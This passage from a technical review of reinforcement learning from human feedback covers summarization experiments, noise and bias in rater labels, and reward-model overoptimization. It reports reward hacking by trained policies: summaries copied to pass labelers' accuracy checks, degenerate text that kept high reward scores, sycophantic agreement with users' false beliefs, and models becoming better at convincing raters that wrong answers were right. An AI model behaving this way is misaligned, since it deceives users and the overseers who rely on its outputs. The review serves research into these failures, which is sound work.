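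In the style tasks, the policy continued short excerpts from books in a positive or a vividly descriptive way. People preferred the continuations of a policy trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for positive mood and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave about the same results. Each training run used 2 million continuations, or 400 per human comparison in the runs with 5,000. The researchers also trained a policy on the scores of a classifier that recognizes positive product reviews. People preferred the policy trained with human comparisons 77% of the time, which suggests that a ready-made measure can miss what readers mean by even something as simple as a positive mood.

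In these tasks, offline labels worked as well as online ones. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the tasks need so little data. They cite earlier work in which a pretrained language model learned to recognize positive and negative text from very few labeled examples. The policy also stayed close to its starting point, about 6 nats from the reference for descriptive writing and 10 for positive mood.

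### The smart copiers

Summarization was harder, and Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 labels each for news articles and for TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a set of Reddit posts with summaries by their writers. They collected most of these labels during training, retrained the reward model 19 times in each run, and paused training whenever the labelers fell behind.

Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The model had largely learned to copy. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit posts and 98% of those for news articles came word for word from the source.

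The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. Across all Reddit posts, 28% of the summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "so." Copying also kept the summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. A model trained first on human-written summaries and then on the comparisons paraphrased much more, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate.

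The instructions required labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A labeler can quickly confirm that a sentence is accurate if it appears word for word in the source, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers relied on this check. If so, the policy learned to pass the check, and, as with the robot hand, a reward model that predicted the labels better would only have led to more copying.

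For summarization, the case for online labels is weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports that people preferred the policy trained on online labels to the one trained on offline labels 71% of the time on TL;DR, but the table of results gives 64% for TL;DR and 65% for news. Ziegler and colleagues also note that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. But they could do only a few training runs, and results varied considerably between runs. On TL;DR, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of its comparisons with the one trained on 30,000. If that result was due to chance, chance could also explain part of the advantage of online labels.

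Collecting labels during training also caused practical problems. A fault in any component stopped the whole system, and by the time the team identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained toward the lowest possible ratings while its text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run was over, and the labelers who saw the outputs had no way to stop it. As a compromise, the team recommended collecting a large batch of labels, training the reward model and then the policy, and collecting the next batch of labels on the new policy's outputs.

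### Better labels and larger models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They returned to the Reddit posts with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, similar in design to GPT-3. They paid labelers by the hour, trained them on examples with explanations, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers had to write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read it would miss. Labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

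The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons, gathered over several rounds. The first reward model trained on about 10,800 comparisons. Half compared a human summary with one from an early supervised model, and the other half compared two of that model's summaries. Later batches added summaries selected by best-of-n and summaries from policies trained against earlier reward models. About 23% of all the comparisons included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the reward model could learn how people judged the kinds of summaries that earlier reward models had rewarded.

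People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better than the smaller policy, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. Without any training on news articles, it also summarized them nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

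Stiennon and colleagues then measured how much more labels and larger reward models improve accuracy. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. The three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added roughly 3.3%, and the next 1.1% would have required another 64,000 labels. Enlarging the reward model takes more computing but no more human time, so it was the easier way to improve accuracy, at least in this range.

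The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had weaknesses that its accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries did not reveal. When one of two summaries swapped the people in a story, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But when a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred that version about 76% of the time. It also scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

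### Pushing the score until it pointed the wrong way

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could safely optimize a policy against a reward model. They trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and labelers compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people's approval fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's score was anti-correlated with human preference, so policies with higher scores wrote summaries that people liked less.

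The most heavily trained policy, about 250 nats from its reference, produced summaries in a strange style. Nearly every one included an accusation that someone was stubbornly doing something, a string of misspelled complaints with three question marks in the middle, and a closing plea such as "pls halp." The summaries usually still conveyed the gist of the original post, which may be why the reward model kept giving them high scores.

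This reward model was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, far more than any of the Atari reward models, but they covered only summaries close to the supervised model's. The most strongly optimized ones came from best-of-63 selection, at about 3 nats from the supervised model, and from a policy at about 2 nats. The experiment pushed the policy about eighty times farther. For their final results, Stiennon and colleagues stopped at 14 nats for the larger policy and 18 for the smaller, and used a reward model whose labels included summaries from policies up to 19 nats away.

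Fitting a reward to human judgment still worked better than using a formula such as ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Selecting too strongly for ROUGE also made summaries worse. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by best-of-n, quality peaked earlier under ROUGE than under their reward models, and at a much lower level. On pairs written by the trained policy, ROUGE agreed with labelers only about half the time, no better than chance. The reward model agreed with them 62% of the time, down from 70% on pairs from the supervised model. People also find the trained policy's pairs harder to tell apart.

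### Settled and unsettled by 2020

By 2020, the four papers had shown that a reward model fitted to a modest number of comparisons can train a policy to do tasks that nobody can write a formula for. The method worked with several learning algorithms, on images and text, and with raters who knew nothing about machine learning. The papers also showed that a reward model can be accurate on the outputs people have judged but badly wrong about those the policy produces as it trains further.

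Researchers still could not reliably predict how many labels a new task would need. Seven hundred were enough to train a simulated robot and 5,000 to give text a cheerful tone, while 64,000 comparisons of summaries still left room for improvement. The early estimate that the cost of labels had fallen to about that of computing did not hold for text. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time, plus about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to train the larger policy.

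It was also unclear how often developers need to collect new labels. The Atari experiments gave strong evidence for collecting them throughout training, the 2019 summarization experiments gave weaker evidence, and the style tasks gave none. New labels may matter more the farther a policy moves from the outputs people have judged. This would fit all of these results, but none of the four papers tested it directly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy against their first-round reward model but did not report how its summaries compared with those of the final policies.

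The success of Stiennon and colleagues is also hard to trace to a single cause, because they changed several things at once. Compared with the 2019 work, they had better-trained labelers, collected labels in batches, used larger models, and started from a policy already trained on human summaries. That starting point may explain much of the decline in copying. When Ziegler and colleagues began from such a policy, the share of copied sentences on TL;DR fell from 71% to 6%, even with the old labels. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to have labelers spend the same number of hours writing summaries for a model to imitate, so they could not say whether comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time.

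All these experiments used tasks that a person can judge in seconds or minutes. Even so, people had approved of a robot hand in front of a camera and a summary made of copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues said the next problem was tasks whose outputs people can't easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate them.

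## Noise, disagreement and bias in the human labels

Two people who compare the same summaries often choose differently. One of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence, and would change their choice on a second look. Or they may have different tastes, with one wanting more detail and the other a shorter text. Raters can also share a bias, such as favoring whatever sounds confident. They then agree with one another, and the error appears only when someone with more time or knowledge checks their choices.

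A label looks the same whether it reflects a rater's slip, a habit that raters share, or a difference in taste, but the remedies differ. Collecting more labels cancels out slips but does not correct a shared habit, and where tastes differ there may be no single right verdict to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual pipeline assumes that every rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling raters who disagree recovers the truth. In practice, some labels reflect only a weak preference that depends on the context, or no preference at all.

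### How often raters agree

Researchers usually check labels by asking two people the same question and counting how often they choose the same output. The table shows results from OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.

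| Task | Raters with each other | Researchers with each other | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive story continuations, best of four (2019) | 38% | 62% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019) | 46% | 61% | 25% |
| Reddit summaries, pairs (2020) | 72% | 73% | 50% |
| News summaries, pairs (2020) | 67% | – | 50% |
| Research reports, pairs (2026) | 71% | – | 50% |

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

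On the 2019 Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). Labelers who all used the same shortcut would produce this pattern, and these labelers did favor summaries made of copied sentences. But the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

Agreement also depends on how close the two outputs are. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed on 69% of pairs from their small supervised model but only about 60% of pairs from their trained policy.

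An agreement rate understates how reliable each rater is. If two raters independently pick the better output with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72% agreement corresponds to raters who are each right about 83% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. That holds only if every disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts were effectively choosing at random. If all the pairs were equally hard, a perfect model would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time.

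The same 72% would result if nobody slipped but 83% of people had one taste and 17% the other. A developer can distinguish slips from differences in taste by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days. They favored the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Differences in taste between people can't explain these changes. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change, but the result suggests that a good part of ordinary disagreement comes from inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

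Some of the disagreement also seems to reflect real differences in taste. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

Discussion also raises agreement. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can reveal a missed error or settle what the task is, although colleagues who talk may also pick up each other's habits.

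### Slips average out

Suppose three raters judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

With five raters, the figure rises to 84%. Real labels follow a similar pattern. On pairs that several people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with a single labeler 72% of the time and with the majority of three labelers 77% of the time. If labelers and researchers each erred independently on 17% of pairs, the formula would give 72% and 78%.

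A reward model does some of this averaging without repeat labels, because it has to fit many similar pairs with the same parameters. Raters' slips bring its scores closer together but don't reverse their order. If 80% of careful verdicts would favor answer A, and raters record the wrong choice 10% of the time, then 74% of the labels favor A. The gap between the two answers' fitted scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, and A still scores higher. A developer can offset much of the shrinkage by lowering the KL penalty.

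Noisy labels are therefore usually worth keeping. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labels that raters gave with low confidence, the reward model became less accurate. Leaving out labels from the workers with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

### A second label or a new pair

With 9,000 labels, a developer can have raters judge 9,000 pairs once or 3,000 pairs three times. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the single labels give 6,300 right verdicts and 2,700 wrong ones, or 3,600 more right than wrong. Majority votes give about 2,350 right and 650 wrong, or 1,700 more right than wrong, and cover a third as many pairs. For training, labeling a new pair is usually better than relabeling an old one, and Stiennon and colleagues collected only one label for most comparisons. Two labels per pair are a particularly poor choice for majority voting, because the second either confirms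 the first or produces a tie.

Repeat labels are more useful for testing than for training. A perfect reward model would score only 70% on a test set of these single labels, but 78% on one labeled by majorities of three. Repeat labels also help a developer find careless raters. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool for this purpose. Repeat labels are also more worthwhile when the outputs cost much more than the labels. A developer who wants to know whether raters are divided over a pair has to ask several of them.

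### A shared habit does not average out

Now suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Collecting more labels only measures the 60% more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give formulas for how such a shift passes through training. If a fraction $p_0$ of labels would favor the longer answer without the habit, and $\bar p$ favor it with the habit, the fitted score gap grows by

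$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.5, so the second term is zero and the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Training with a KL penalty of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. If the reference policy writes the two answers equally often, the best policy under this reward and penalty writes the longer one 98% of the time.

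| Labels favoring the longer answer | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Longer answer's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% |
| 65% | 0.61 | about 450 | 99.8% |

Majority voting reduces slips but strengthens a habit that raters share. In the last row, three raters each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and their majority vote would choose it 65% of the time.

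These figures describe the ideal end of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the actual change depends on the policy, the training algorithm and how the reward varies across other outputs. Real answers also differ in quality, so a shorter answer can still win if it is better by more than 0.41 points, a fairly clear advantage that would lead 60% of unbiased raters to prefer it.

The paper suggests that people who label distressing material under pressure may start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. If this affected 20% of labels and made those labels 15 percentage points more likely to favor comforting answers, the rate across the whole dataset would rise by 3 points. The paper has no measurements of this effect in preference labels, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation.

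However, its point about shared working conditions applies more widely. Raters at one company often have the same instructions, schedule and material, so their errors may be correlated. If errors within groups of $n$ raters have correlation $\rho$, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size as the actual sample size divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters giving one label each are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels. Correlation makes estimates less precise, but a shared habit that pushes all labels the same way would also bias the reward model, even if the raters never influenced each other.

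### Length

The 60% in the example is close to the rate among real labelers. Across three sets of Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' data, labelers chose the longer summary in 54% to 57% of pairs. Some of this preference is good judgment, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

The bias was stronger in their larger reward model, which undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. When an edit lengthened the summary, the model chose the improved version 89% of the time, as often as people did.

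For chatbot answers, *Preference learning in shades of gray* provides weaker evidence. Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, then gave the models four extra measurements: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. Accuracy rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the models received all four measurements at once, and each had only a weak effect by itself, so the result doesn't show how much length matters.

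### Agreement with the user

A model is *sycophantic* when it agrees with a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found this behavior in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing human comparisons. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

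That finding did not explain how a tendency in the labels becomes stronger in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that light training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

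As n grew, best-of-n selection with the reward model chose sycophantic answers more often on some questions and less often on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a policy more truthful on one question and more sycophantic on another, and an average over all questions can hide the increase in sycophancy.

Training may not increase agreement with users' false beliefs even if raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose a policy can write ten different corrections of a false belief, all equally likely. Raters prefer an agreeing answer 60% of the time when it is compared with any of the first nine corrections, but only 1% of the time when it is compared with the tenth, which is unusually clear. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the comparisons overall. Yet its average lead in score is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.6 \approx -0.09$, so light training moves the policy toward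 correcting the user, because the large loss to the tenth correction outweighs the narrow wins over the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake will tend to choose the answer that repeats it. Developers could test this by having both the prompt's writer and someone else rate the same answers.

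### Wrong answers that convince raters

A policy might also learn to write wrong answers that are harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people that the answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

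In a follow-up, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the cause. They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the policy could not have determined the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model never saw any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The original paper's first author told them that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, though those judges had other aids.

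Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model and gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories, as in the original, accuracy hardly improved, so access to the full text accounts for much of the gain.

They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming models, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people. The original experiment still shows that people given a few minutes can miss persuasive errors. But it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes such errors more common, because neither the policy nor the reward model had the information needed to do better.

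### One score for a divided population

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and nobody makes a mistake. The reward model receives the same labels as in the length example and learns the same gap of 0.41. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time, and the 40% hardly ever get the answer they want. The labels also don't record how much each group cares, so A might be slightly more convenient for the majority and useless to everyone else.

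Disagreement between labels can have stranger effects when there are more than two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines preferences from different contexts using the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

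The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. If raters compare every pair equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The left side rises with $r(a)$, so the answer with the highest average win rate gets the highest score. When a third answer, C, is added, the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Although most people prefer A to B, training now favors B, and at a penalty of 0.1 it multiplies the odds of B relative to A by about 21.

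B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But without C, A would have won, so the outcome depends on which other answers the developer happened to include in the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that people may judge the answer very differently. The developer can then train on a low estimate of the score instead of the average, which favors answers that few people would strongly dislike. In their experiments with chatbots, this made the models less vulnerable to prompts designed to get harmful answers. But if each pair of answers has only one anonymous label, the developer may not be able to tell whether a wide distribution comes from frequent labeling mistakes or from a divided population.

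Developers can also fit a separate score for each group or rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that kept individual annotators' views could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. This requires knowing who gave each label, which public datasets often don't record. It also leaves less data for each score. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over five groups, each group has 2,000.

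Another approach is to add some of the missing context to the reward model's input. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* added notes about each user, and its model predicted users' clear preferences 72.8% of the time. Existing reward models given the same notes averaged only 58.8%, so the notes alone were not enough. The new model was also trained on people's judgments of answers to their own questions. Most of its criteria concerned general qualities of the answer, so part of the gain may have come from learning preferences these participants shared. The test was also small, with only 291 pairs.

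With any of these methods, someone still has to decide whose preferences count when a single answer must serve everyone. A developer who trains one reward model on pooled labels decides this by choosing the raters. Of the 21 labelers who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree. The researchers wrote that when people disagree about what a model should do, developers should hire labelers from the groups the model will affect, and should probably not treat their own judgments as the standard.

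## What happens when a policy is optimized hard against a learned reward

A reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. On the outputs people have rated, these errors may roughly cancel. Training a policy against the reward model makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or merely overrated. Underrated outputs become rarer, so they offset less of the overrating. As a result, the trained policy's outputs usually score too high on average, even if the rated outputs did not.

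### A rare answer that takes over

Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before normalization, where $r$ is the reward model's score. An output's weight therefore grows exponentially with the amount by which it is overrated. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The plain one is worth 0 points, the good one 1 and the flawed one −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flawed answer 3. The reference policy writes the flawed answer once in a thousand tries.

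| Policy | Plain | Good | Flawed | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 46% | 53% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 21% | 67% | 12% | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.4% | 9% | 91% | 2.81 | −0.81 |

The reward model's average error is 0.004 points on the reference policy's outputs and 3.6 points on those of the last policy, which is only about 6 nats away. A developer who checked a thousand reference outputs would see the flawed answer about once on average, and might not see it at all.

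A low error on the training data therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically, using a small neural network as the reward model and a true reward that depends on a single hidden direction in the data. In their analysis, a lower penalty brings the policy closer to the best outputs but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only some penalties are safe. The safe range shrinks if the developer uses an imperfect reward model to decide which training examples matter most.

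### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes during optimization. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, in place of human raters. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as the winner, with no simulated labeling errors. The researchers trained proxy reward models of different sizes on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

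They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the curve bends down.

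Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit best. They chose the best-of-n formula using only results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

There is a mathematical reason for using the square root. Suppose training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $t$ is small. The average gold reward then rises by about $t$ times the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards, while the KL divergence grows by about $t^2$ times half the proxy's variance. Eliminating $t$ gives

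$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2}\;\rho\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards on the reference policy's outputs and $\sigma_{\text{gold}}$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. Four times the divergence therefore brings only twice the gain, even before overoptimization begins. Aouad and colleagues prove that if gold rewards follow a normal distribution, no policy can gain more than this formula gives for a perfect correlation.

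### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

(A caption in the paper calls $a/2b$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, which puts the peak at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

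With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats. Solving $\ln n - (n-1)/n = 6.25$ gives $n$ of about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With best-of-n, sixteen outputs per prompt bring 79% of the possible gain, and getting the rest takes almost ninety times as many. Going past the peak does little harm here, since even at 60,000 outputs the gold reward is only 0.09 points below its maximum. According to the formula, losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion outputs per prompt, which is too many to generate in practice.

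Reinforcement learning has no such safeguard, because more training steps can keep moving the policy away from the reference. The peak is also hard to locate in advance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at about 20 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.35 moves the peak to about 41 nats, so a small error in estimating $b$ can double the distance that looks safe.

### Larger reward models, larger policies and the KL penalty

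Larger reward models did better under both methods. For best-of-n, $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ fell as the reward models grew, so the curve peaked later and higher. Since the trend was smooth, a developer could in principle estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

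Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold rewards. NVIDIA's more recent experience with Nemotron 3 Ultra was that larger policies increasingly exploit reward models, which suggests that the similarity Gao and colleagues found may not hold for much larger and more capable policies.

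KL divergence was a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther for the same gain and began to overoptimize at a greater distance. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. In plots of gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL budget chosen for best-of-n therefore can't be used to decide how long to run PPO.

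Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but its gold reward was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to the reference, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the reference, even without an explicit penalty.

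### Why some errors only waste effort and others do harm

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of such failures into four types.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs when the proxy equals the gold reward plus unrelated noise. Let $X$ be the gold reward and $Z$ independent noise, both normally distributed. For an output whose proxy reward $X + Z$ is $c$, the expected gold reward is

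$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the fraction is one half. An output with a proxy reward 4 points above average then has an expected gold reward only 2 points above average, because noise accounts for the other 2. This kind of error makes optimization less effective, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected gold reward.

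*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes the policy into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the gold reward. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The noise formula doesn't apply here because the error depends on the output and grows as the policy moves away from the rated data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward, and therefore most of $b$, to this effect. They suggest that $b$ shrinks in larger reward models because they stay accurate over a wider range of outputs.

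In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, such as answer length. Gao and colleagues expected this to affect their curves much as noise does. *Adversarial Goodhart* would require a policy that actively manipulates the reward model. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for more capable ones.

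### Errors with heavy tails

How much protection a KL limit gives also depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference, and still be no better than the reference in true quality.

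Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. A policy that makes errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points, at a distance of about 0.01 nats. If it instead makes errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, it gains the same 10 points at under 0.0002 nats. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, which is not heavy-tailed, the same gain would take about 10 nats, however large the errors were.

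Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true quality rise without limit when true quality has no upper limit and the errors in the reward are independent of it and not heavy-tailed.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed, but the larger model's rewards for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 points.

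Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. The independence assumption is more likely to be the problem, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems not to hold in practice. In the three-answer example, the only error is at most 4 points, but it is on the worst answer, and that is enough to ruin the policy.

### The same rise and fall in direct preference optimization

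Overoptimization in DPO follows a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

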